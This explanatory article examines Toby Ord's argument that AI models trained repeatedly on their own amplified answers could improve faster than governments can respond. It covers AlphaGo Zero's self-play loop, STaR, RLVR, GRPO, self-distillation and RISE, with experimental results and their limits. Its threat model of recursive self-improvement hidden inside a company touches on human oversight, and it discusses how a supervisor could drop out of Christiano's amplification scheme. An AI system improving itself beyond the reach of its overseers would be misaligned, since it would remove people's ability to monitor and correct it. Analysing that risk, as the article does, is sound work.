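# Whether AI systems trained repeatedly on their own improved outputs could advance faster than governments can respond

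## The argument, and the Go program it is modelled on

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. Its developer can improve its answers by training it further, which changes the numerical weights that make up the network. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model more computation each time someone uses it, so that it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord described how a company might combine these two methods in a loop. It would use extra computation to get better answers from a model, train a new model to give those answers immediately, and then use extra computation on the new model.

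If each pass made the model a little better and took little time, its abilities might improve a lot within weeks or months. Legislation usually takes longer. Whether AI could advance faster than governments can respond in this way depends partly on how well the loop works with language models, how soon anyone outside the company would notice, and how long a government would then need to put a rule into force.

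*Amplification* means getting better answers from a fixed model by using more computation when it runs. Developers call that computation *inference compute*, and they call the computation used to change the weights *training compute*. *Distillation* means training a model to reproduce, with less computation, the outputs of a stronger or more computationally demanding system. A *round* is one amplification followed by one distillation.

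News reports also use "distillation" in a narrower sense, to mean that a company trains its model on the outputs of a rival's better model in order to catch up cheaply. In Ord's loop, the teacher and the pupil are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is extra time to think. Copying a rival helps a company that is behind, but the loop, if it works, would also help the leading company, which has no better model to copy.

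*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to create more capable AI systems, with or without human involvement. Training AI systems repeatedly on their own improved outputs is a modest case of it, because the model produces the training material for its successor while people still choose the method.

### The argument step by step

When Ord wrote, an older way of improving AI models seemed to be failing. Companies had relied mainly on enlarging pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but in late 2024 the press reported that the leading companies were disappointed with the latest results. Meanwhile, OpenAI had announced o1, a model whose scores on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more inference compute.

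Ord asked where all this extra inference compute would go. If it went into answering customers, every good answer would be expensive. The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people, and the world would get some warning. But a company that put the same computation into training would pay for it once, and could then sell the improved model at the old price per answer. Written out as premises and conclusions, the argument about the loop runs like this:

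1. A model that spends more inference compute gives better answers than the same model answering straight off.
2. Its developer can train a new model to give something close to those better answers straight off, at the old running cost.
3. The new model, once amplified, does better than the old model did when amplified. The developer can therefore repeat the two steps, and can do so many times before the gains run out.
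4. A round takes much less time than the gap between one major pre-training run and the next.
5. So capability could rise quickly inside a company.
6. The company does all of this before it releases anything, and outsiders learn what models can do mainly from the released ones.
7. So outsiders might not know that it was happening.

Fast progress would be worse if it were hidden, because visible progress would at least alarm people. Ord expects that if progress were hidden, the public and politicians would have nothing to try for themselves, so opinion would not shift and the eventual release would be a more abrupt shock. People outside the companies also couldn't be sure whether powerful AI had come closer, so it would be hard to know when to take emergency measures. Ord therefore favours rules that require companies to disclose what their best models can do now and what they plan next, not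 least because the European Union's AI Act, on Ord's reading, demands oversight only at deployment.

The argument depends mainly on what happens when the process is repeated. By 2025 hardly anyone disputed that longer thinking improves a model's answers on some tasks, or that a cheap model can learn from an expensive one. Those facts guarantee one improvement, but they don't determine the size of the next. If each round brought half the gain of the one before, even endless rounds would add up to only twice the first gain, which a developer would find welcome but limited.

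Ord lists several ways the loop could fail. After very few rounds, it might reach a plateau, where further rounds no longer improve the model. Each new model might need many more parameters (weights) to learn what the amplified one can do. The rounds might take too long, or the developer might need too many of them. The engineering might take years. Or the loop might work only in mathematics and programming, which would give superhuman ability in several new fields but not in every field.

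Later in 2025, in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ord gave the literal version of the loop less than a 50% chance of working for language models, and then said "maybe" 10%. Ord called the chance that something similar would work "non-negligible and I think substantial". Ord worried that the process might stall at its first step instead of its thousandth, and that many skills offer no clear signal of success. For example, nobody can send a regulator ten thousand emails to find out which ones persuade. Ord's argument is therefore a reason to take explosive progress seriously as a possibility, but Ord did not forecast it.

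### Earlier forms of the idea

The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in a later study of the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky). Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

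Ord's loop can start with any model whose answers improve with more thinking time, whereas Good's machine must already be better than every human designer before the process can begin. But the loop is also more limited. It repeats one method that people chose in advance, and that method can stop producing improvements. Good's machine could rethink everything about its successor, including how to build it.

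The loop dates from 2017, when, according to Ord, three groups arrived at it independently. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, May 2017) presented an algorithm called Expert Iteration, which splits a problem into planning and generalising. A tree search, which examines possible moves and the replies to them, does the planning. A neural network learns from the plans, generalises them to new situations, and then guides the next tree search, which produces stronger plans. The title refers to a distinction in psychology between quick intuition ("System 1"), which the network supplies here, and slow deliberation ("System 2"), which the search supplies.

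Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI safe, came to the same structure while working on how people can supervise a system whose work is too good for them to judge. He proposed giving a person an hour and a weak AI assistant to consult thousands of times. The pair would be slow and expensive to run, but it would make better judgments than either could alone. A developer would then train a new assistant to reach the pair's decisions more quickly, give that assistant to the person, and repeat the process. If the first assistant was aligned with the person's interests, and neither the consultation nor the training changed that, the last one would be aligned too, however capable it had become.

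That second "if" drew objections. In a reply on the website of MIRI, a Californian research institute, Yudkowsky rejected the general assumption that a system built from well-intentioned parts must itself be well-intentioned. The parts might jointly carry out an algorithm that none of them understands, so none could tell whether it served good or evil. The loss of the human supervisor since 2017 matters more to Ord's argument. Christiano put a person in every round to keep the growing system under control. But a person who needs an hour per judgment is the slowest part of the process, so a company in a hurry could keep the loop and remove the supervisor.

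### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Ord's main evidence that the two steps can repeat many times is a program that plays the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Lee had begun by imitating human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random weights and trained without any human games.

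The program is built around one neural network, which takes in a board position and gives two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, is a number that estimates who will win, from −1 when the player to move is sure to lose up to +1 when that player is sure to win. The network produces both without looking ahead to later moves.

Amplification comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring the tree of possible continuations. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Every simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play, choosing at each point the move with the highest value of Q + U. Here Q is the average evaluation that earlier simulations found beyond that move, and U is a bonus for moves that deserve a closer look:

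U = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability the network gave the move before any search, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Early on, the bonus dominates, so the search favours moves the network rated as probable. The bonus shrinks as a move is visited more often, and the search then chooses the move less if its consequences look bad. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program runs the network once and uses the resulting v to update the averages for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, it counts how often it tried each move from the current position and turns the counts into a new list of probabilities, π. These usually favour much stronger moves than p does.

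Suppose the network initially gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 10%. The search explores both, finds that A leads to a bad position ten moves later, and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B, so B's probability in π is 75%.

Distillation is the training step that carries this discovery back into the network. The program plays a game against itself to the end, choosing its moves by π, and the rules settle who won. Each position s from the game then goes into the training data together with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the weights θ so as to reduce the loss

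l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was far off. The middle term is large when the network gave low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the network from merely memorising its games. (This c is a different constant from the one in the search.) After training, the network gives move B a higher probability before any search, so the next round starts from that improvement and its search can use its simulations to explore what happens after B.

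The loss function trains the network on two targets, one more reliable than the other. The network learns which moves to prefer from the search, which can be wrong because it relies on the network's own evaluations. It learns which positions win from the result of the game, and the rules determine that result. Without game results, the program could drift into reinforcing its own mistakes about Go.

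In each round, the best version so far played 25,000 games, with random noise added to its searches so that it would try moves it might otherwise ignore. Training used the most recent 500,000 games, or twenty rounds' worth. After every 1,000 training steps, a new candidate played 400 games against the best version and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. These steps ran in parallel, so the rounds overlapped.

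These contests turned out not to be essential either. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, did without them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it kept a single network and updated it continually. The field's vocabulary has since come to reflect the likeness to Christiano's scheme. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) calls AlphaZero's cycle of search and training an "amplification process" that takes a network from random play to superhuman play without further human input.

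### Two runs and their results

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time starting from random weights. The second run used a network with twice as many residual blocks, which are groups of layers.

| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Rounds, at 25,000 games each | 196 | 1,160 |
| Average time per round | 22 minutes | 50 minutes |

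Ord's essay confuses the program's two training runs. It gives 4.9 million games for the forty-day run, and a footnote derives 1,960 rounds from that figure. Those games belong to the three-day run, and at 25,000 games per round they amount to 196 rounds. The longer run comes to about 1,160 rounds, which fits Ord's later remark to 80,000 Hours that DeepMind took more than a thousand steps up the ladder. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument. If anything, the corrected figures make the improvement look steeper, since the program went from random moves to a level beyond AlphaGo Lee in fewer than 200 rounds.

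In the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for months. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues matched the two under the conditions of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The program from the forty-day run then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had started from human games and had won 60–0 online against the strongest professionals. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's public announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a small improvement in each iteration.

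In a side experiment, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player still beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Imitation tends to stop near the level of whoever is being imitated, a limit the loop avoided because its teacher improved along with it.

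The ratings show how much of the search's strength the network absorbed through distillation. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. After forty days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. When the same network played the move it rated best without searching ahead, it reached 3,055, which Ord puts at roughly the level of a human professional. That is also within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors.

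Without search, the network's rating of 3,055 was still 2,130 points below the 5,185 it reached with search, a gap at which the weaker player should win fewer than one game in 100,000. Part of the gap comes from the test conditions, which allowed five seconds per move, about twelve times the thinking time in the training games. Even so, the network failed to learn most of what the search could find.

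This helps to explain the plateau. Ord describes the forty-day run as ending when the unamplified network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of the amplified one. A loop of this kind can stop because amplification no longer finds anything better, as would happen if the program played perfectly, or because the network cannot learn what amplification finds. The remaining gap suggests the second reason. Search still found far better moves than the network chose without it, but a forty-block network could not learn to choose those moves without searching. A larger network might have improved further, which is Ord's worry about models that need ever more parameters. The two runs cannot show whether it would have, because DeepMind changed the size of the network and the length of the training together.

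AlphaGo Zero is also a limited example of self-improvement. It got better at Go but not at building Go programs. DeepMind's researchers designed the network, the search and the training schedule, and they retuned the search settings between the two runs, though nobody intervened during a run.

### What made Go favourable

The program had an exact simulator. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built in, starting with perfect knowledge of the rules. The search could therefore compute the exact board position after any move, however far ahead it looked, with very little computation. A program that plans in the outside world can only estimate the results of its actions, and its errors grow with every step it looks ahead.

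Go also has a clear winner. Every game ended after at most 722 moves, and a fixed procedure then counted the score. The scoring rules that people use are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so DeepMind trained the program with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result for any final position. Success in most other human activities is probably harder to define, since even a game as formal as Go needed this adjustment.

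Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of equal strength at every stage, which helped because a beginner learns little from playing a champion. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, in which examples progress from easy to hard without anyone arranging them. AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi shows that the method works beyond Go, but those games share all of these advantages. Ord told 80,000 Hours that AlphaZero could not play games that involve chance or hidden information, such as card games.

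Finally, the network was small enough to run 1,600 times in 0.4 seconds. Self-play still took a lot of computation, and AlphaZero's training occupied thousands of Google's chips for several days. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, cut the computation about fifty-fold compared with similar methods, and Wu's program KataGo overtook a leading replication of AlphaZero after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Even without amplification, language models need far more computation than Go networks. On Ord's rough figures, a model of GPT-4's class has a trillion parameters and works through them once for each of the thousand or so word fragments in an ordinary answer.

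## How language models are trained on their own improved answers

A developer can train a language model in rounds like AlphaGo Zero's, with repeated attempts in place of tree search. The model tries each problem many times, and the developer keeps the attempts that reached the right answer and trains the model to write more answers like those. Mathematics and programming suit the method best, because a computer can check the results.

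### One round, step by step

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, set out a typical procedure. The developer starts with a base model, a small set of problems with fully worked solutions, and a much larger set for which it has only the final answers. It first fine-tunes the base model on the worked solutions, which means training it a little further on them, so that the model learns to reason at length. Each round then has three steps:

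1. The current model writes several solutions to every problem in the larger set.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and keeps the solutions that match.
3. The developer fine-tunes the base model on the worked solutions plus the kept ones. The result is the current model for the next round.

Steps 1 and 2 amplify the model, because ten attempts checked against an answer key produce a correct solution far more often than one attempt does. Step 3 is the distillation. Zhong and colleagues return to the base model in every round, because training the same copy repeatedly would overfit it. Each round therefore passes only model-written text to the next.

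A company could sell a model that thinks for longer, but nobody can check its answers against a key when the correct answers are unknown. A round of training is useful only if what the model learns from problems with known answers also helps it solve other problems.

### Which problems a round can teach

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 16 attempts, the chance is 81.5% when p = 0.1 but only 1.6% when p = 0.001.

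Suppose the developer has 1,000 problems of each kind. About 815 of the easier ones will yield at least one correct solution to train on, but only about 16 of the harder ones will. The training material is even more lopsided, with about 1,600 correct solutions to the easier problems and 16 to the harder ones. So the round mostly makes the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

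| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 16 | Both successes and failures in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | over 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The model also learns little from problems it nearly always solves. The most useful problems are the ones it solves only some of the time.

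Zhong and colleagues found this imbalance when they gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models roughly 8,300 medical exam questions, with ten attempts at each. Even the 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on more than 500 questions, and most of the resulting training material was easy.

A model may still come to solve a hard problem by practising on related ones. If that practice raises its chance of solving the problem from 0.001 to 0.01 per attempt, the next round has a 14.9% chance of producing a correct answer. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical analysis of this feedback, in which a better model gets more of its answers accepted and so has more to train on in the next round. The analysis also accounts for eventual saturation, when most answers already pass and few are left to add.

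### From filtered answers to self-distillation

The procedure above derives from STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. In the version Zhong and colleagues tested, the model makes one attempt per problem. ReST-EM, from 2023, samples several attempts per problem and trains on all the correct ones. Both methods discard incorrect attempts.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses a model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. It rewards the model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that RLVR needs no human feedback and combines generating data and training in a single loop. The developer takes a small batch of problems, samples a group of attempts at each, adjusts the weights slightly, and samples again from the adjusted model, so each round is only one training step.

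In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for RLVR, attempt i receives a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm turns the reward into a score by comparing the attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each success scores about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Training then raises the probability of every token (word fragment) in the successful attempts and lowers it in the failed ones. Often all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, in which case every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* that within 100 training steps, more than half of GRPO's batches gave no signal.

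GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same score, so if a program contains a correct loop and then one logical error, both get the same penalty. On-policy self-distillation, which several groups developed in early 2026, scores each token separately. "On-policy" means that the model trains on text it has just written.

Zhao and colleagues use one model in two roles. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher is the same model with a worked solution added to its input. It writes nothing, but at every point in the student's attempt it gives a probability for each possible next token, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For a problem x with worked solution y*, and an attempt ŷ that is N tokens long, the loss is

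L = (1/N) × Σₙ KL( p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ₁…ŷₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₙ₋₁) )

averaged over problems and attempts. Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token. KL measures how far apart they are, by summing p_T(v) × log(p_T(v)/p_S(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of finding the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. Suppose the student has written "f′(x) = 6x +" and assigns the correct next token, "2", a probability of 60%. The teacher, which can see the solution, assigns it 95%. With all other tokens grouped together, this position adds 0.95 × log(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.4), or about 0.33, to the sum. Positions where the two assign the same probabilities add zero. The student can therefore learn from a failed attempt, even if every other attempt would have failed too.

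The method samples much less text than GRPO. Zhao and colleagues used one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens in their GRPO runs. After 100 steps with the method, average accuracy on three sets of contest problems had risen from 61.8% to 63.4% for Qwen3-8B, from 61.2% to 61.4% for the 4-billion-parameter version, and from 37.1% to 42.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The larger two had scored higher at earlier checkpoints, so their gains had shrunk by step 100.

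How much of this counts as *self*-improvement depends on where the teacher's extra information comes from. Zhao and colleagues used worked solutions written by a more powerful model, and Zhong and colleagues took their starting solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger Chinese model. A related method, SDPO, is closer to a closed loop. Its teacher has access to feedback from the environment, such as the error message from a failed program, according to the explainer *On-Policy Self-Distillation for RL* (Zhoutong, 2026).

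### How much each round adds

Zhong and colleagues ran several methods for three rounds on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, training and testing them on medical exam questions and school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Their own method, HSIR, recovers failed attempts that reached the right answer partway through and discards repetitive solutions. Its preference version trains the model on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts.

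| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.45 | 64.31 | 65.06 | 64.82 |
| ReST-EM | 62.45 | 67.15 | 69.02 | 69.73 |
| HSIR, fine-tuning | 62.45 | 69.16 | 70.68 | 71.33 |
| HSIR, preference pairs | 62.45 | 70.86 | 72.16 | 73.35 |

ReST-EM gained 4.70 points, then 1.87, then 0.71 over three rounds, so each round after the first added about 40% as much as the one before. If that ratio held, endless further rounds would add less than half a point in total. Growth in its training set also slowed, from an average of 44,700 solutions to 51,000 and then 53,600. STaR was already getting worse in its third round. The preference version of HSIR slowed much less, gaining 1.19 points in its third round against 1.30 in its second, but three rounds are too few to tell where its gains would stop.

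Training a model on one subject sometimes made it worse at another. When Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with an older preference method, its accuracy on medical questions fell from 52.6% after the first round to 41.3% after the third, a loss that HSIR avoided.

Repeated training also stopped helping in an experiment on formal mathematics. *ImProver 2* (2026) describes a model that rewrites computer-checked proofs, for instance to make them shorter. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds brought no further gain or made the model worse. The paper attributes this to saturation, meaning that once the model had learned the most common and productive rewriting patterns, its new attempts contained little that was new to it.

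### RISE and the extrapolated teacher

A self-made teacher is useful only as long as it stays ahead of the student. In September 2026 three researchers at Salesforce proposed a way to build a fresh teacher at every step. Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, start with an ordinary RLVR update, which moves the model's weights from θ_old to θ_new. They then assume that more training would continue in roughly the same direction, and construct a hypothetical future model by going further along it:

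θ_future = θ_old + β × (θ_new − θ_old), with β greater than 1

With β = 1.2, the hypothetical model lies 20% beyond the real update. The student then trains to match that model's next-token probabilities on the attempts it has already written, and the cycle repeats. A second version of RISE extrapolates the output probabilities instead of the weights.

Each iteration used 64 or 128 problems with eight attempts at each, and each run made a single pass through its training problems. On six mathematics tests, the better version of RISE raised Qwen3-8B's score from 43.2% to 62.7%, compared with 60.0% for GRPO alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 50.2% with RISE and 45.4% with GRPO, while OLMo3-7B, an open American model, scored 56.4% with RISE and 47.6% with GRPO. The advantage shrank to 1.2 points for a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. In programming, RISE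 raised scores faster than GRPO but finished at about the same level.

Most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B therefore came from RLVR, and RISE added a few points. Qwen3 has a *thinking mode*, in which it writes out long reasoning before its answer, and Li and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models with this mode off. On AIME 2024, a hard American school contest, RISE raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.1% to 58.1%. But Zhao and colleagues measured 75.8% on the same contest for the original Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and a much higher limit on answer length. RISE may mostly have taught the model to solve, with thinking mode off, some of the problems it could already solve with the mode on. That would be a successful distillation, but Ord's argument also requires the new model to do better than the old one when both use long reasoning.

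Two further experiments are relevant to how long such a process can run. When Li and colleagues removed the check on answers and extrapolated from self-distillation alone, training collapsed within 60 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell to 2.4%, and the model's answers grew until they reached the length limit. The researchers also tried larger values of β at different stages of an ordinary GRPO run. At step 50, β = 2 raised the score by 7.3 points. At step 100, the same value lowered it by 15 points, and at step 200 even β = 1.5 lowered it by 7.7.

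Li and colleagues explain the narrowing with a simple model. Suppose training moves in a straight line towards the best policy the reward can produce, and has covered a fraction f of the distance. Extrapolating from the starting point then brings the teacher closer to the goal than the student only if β is less than 2/f − 1. This limit is 3 at half the distance and about 1.2 at 90%. In this model RISE reaches a fixed goal faster, but the teacher can improve on the student by less and less as the student approaches that goal. Li and colleagues call the method recursive, and it does build each teacher from the latest student, but they also write that it adds no task information beyond what RLVR provides.

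### Why self-distillation sometimes makes reasoning worse

A model can get worse even when every answer it trains on is correct. Kim, Luo and colleagues traced this to the model expressing less doubt, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (March 2026). They gave 100 mathematics problems to a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without the solution, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182 times. With the solution in its input, it wrote fewer than 1,900 tokens and used such words about nine times.

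They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on answers the model had written without seeing the solution changed little, but training on those written with the solution in view cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 20.2%. The model had learned to write as if the answer were already known, so it no longer regularly detected errors in its reasoning. On-policy self-distillation similarly lowered the AIME 2024 score by about 40%.

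Shorter answers and lower scores appeared together, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, so Kim and colleagues ran a direct test. They used GRPO without self-distillation and penalised ten words that express uncertainty. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. Expressing less doubt therefore seems to explain part of the damage from self-distillation, and perhaps more than the experiment captured, since a model can express doubt in many other words.

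Earlier studies had found that self-distillation improved results in chemistry. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry set contained only six main types of problem, while their mathematics set had 14,000 distinct problems and they tested the model on different problems. When they trained on 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems with much shorter answers. But the smaller the training set, the more the model's scores fell on unfamiliar contests, a decline that the training scores did not show.

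Kim and colleagues got their best results when they kept the original model as the teacher. When they gradually updated the teacher to match the student, repetition made the problem worse, because the student learned to sound confident and the updated teacher then trained it to sound even more confident. Ord's loop has to replace the teacher to keep improving, so it can have the same problem whenever the teacher's advantage comes from seeing the solution.

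This seems to conflict with the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose training improved accuracy on mathematics. Their training details may partly explain the difference. They also kept the teacher fixed, and they limited how much any single token could contribute to the loss, because connecting words would otherwise have outweighed the mathematics.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, an October audit from Meta, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found another reason. They varied separately whether the teacher saw the solution and whether the teacher and student used thinking mode. When both used thinking mode, ordinary self-distillation left the Qwen3 models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting level after 100 steps. The largest gains came when a teacher in thinking mode trained a student that answered without thinking mode, and for the two larger models the teacher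 did better without the solution, by 15.2 and 8.6 points.

This is almost exactly the first half of Ord's loop, because a model that reasons at length teaches a copy of itself to answer more directly, with no outside solution. But when teacher and student have the same input and the same mode, their probabilities are identical and the loss is zero. To repeat the loop, the developer needs a better thinking mode. Qiu and Agarwal found gains of 0.7 to 1.9 points over the starting models with thinking mode on, using a modified method called Purified OPSD, which reduces the influence of signals that come only from the solution.

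### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, should rise while pass@k for a large k stays the same.

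Pass@k can even fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy has risen from 3.5% to 45%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families and sizes. All the reasoning paths that the trained models used were already present in their base models, which also solved some problems that the trained models no longer could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains this limit by noting that when none of a model's attempts at a problem is correct, training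 has no successful reasoning to reinforce, and that these are the problems on which the model most needs new reasoning. AlphaGo Zero avoided this difficulty because every game it played against itself had a winner, however badly both sides played.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which reports training models on families of problems that the base model never solved (pass@k was zero). Training first rewarded partial progress and only later required a fully correct answer. After a long period of failure, the models suddenly mastered these families. They could then extend and recombine what they had learned, but kept failing on what the paper calls "transformative" shifts. In easier settings, the study found that training mainly made existing skills more reliable.

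Other recent evidence is less decisive. Li and colleagues report that RISE raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 by 9.6 points over GRPO for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, more than it raised average accuracy. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and beating GRPO does not show that the model can do anything its base model couldn't. Qiu and Agarwal repeatedly trained models on problems the models had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking mode off. Afterwards the models still succeeded on only 3% to 7% of attempts in that mode, though they succeeded on 62% to 78% with thinking mode on. The runs were very short, at most about 30 weight updates, so longer training might have achieved more.

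These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, training mostly strengthens what a model already does occasionally. Going further requires help, such as partial credit or an easier path to the hard problems, and in these studies people designed that help. A training loop meant to run without people would have to produce that help itself.

Greater reliability can still create abilities that are new for practical purposes. Suppose a task needs five steps, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the task about once in 100,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time, even though it could already do every step. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models acquired basic skills through fine-tuning and learned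 to combine them through reinforcement learning. A government worried about what a model can do would have to treat such a change as a new ability, whichever side is right about where it came from.

### What is public about the leading companies

Frontier AI developers are publicly known to use RLVR. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems in which reinforcement learning for reasoning became central. DeepSeek has published its method, which starts from a base model and reinforces the reasoning patterns that lead to correct answers. The Chinese model GLM-5 also learned from an earlier version of itself. Zhoutong explains that its developers first trained it to reason, then used that version as a teacher while training it to carry out long tasks as an agent. They did this mainly to keep the model from forgetting its earlier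 skills.

Large companies also study self-distillation openly. Researchers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce took part in the experiments described above, but the models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters. Gains might fade more slowly in a much larger model, because it solves more hard problems at least occasionally and so has more to learn from. They might instead fade sooner if the model already solves most of the problems that a computer can check.

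The published methods don't show whether a leading company is running Ord's loop. A company can use RLVR heavily on each new model without training that model on the amplified answers of its finished predecessor. To find out, an outsider would need to know which model produced the training material, how many times the company had repeated the process, and how much each round had improved the model with thinking time held equal.

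## Why the loop depends on checking answers

Nearly all the methods described so far discard or penalise wrong answers. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time and its developer trains it on every solution it writes, about 30% of the training solutions will be right, so the model will learn to be right about 30% of the time, as it already was. A round of training helps only if something makes the training text better than the model's unaided output. Usually that is a *verifier*, which determines which outputs are good enough to train on. It can be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a person or another model.

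Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, give a short proof. Training on a token v moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(v), which makes v more likely. If the model picked v according to its own probabilities, the average movement is

Σ p(v) ∇ log p(v) = Σ ∇p(v) = ∇ Σ p(v) = ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. Each token pulls the model towards itself, and on average the pulls cancel.

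### The gap between generating and verifying

Many problems are easier to check than to solve. People who could never complete a sudoku grid can still confirm that a completed one is correct. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls the difference the *generation-verification gap* and treats it as the source of self-improvement. The model's answers must also vary, because a verifier can't select better answers if they are all the same.

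*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as the verifier's accuracy when it chooses one answer from n attempts at each problem, minus the accuracy of single attempts. If the gap is positive, the model can learn from the verifier's choices.

Even a majority vote among the model's own answers can be more accurate than a single answer. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers. With a hundred attempts, the right answer almost always gets the most votes. But if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the wrong answer almost always wins, and training the model on that result makes the mistake more common.

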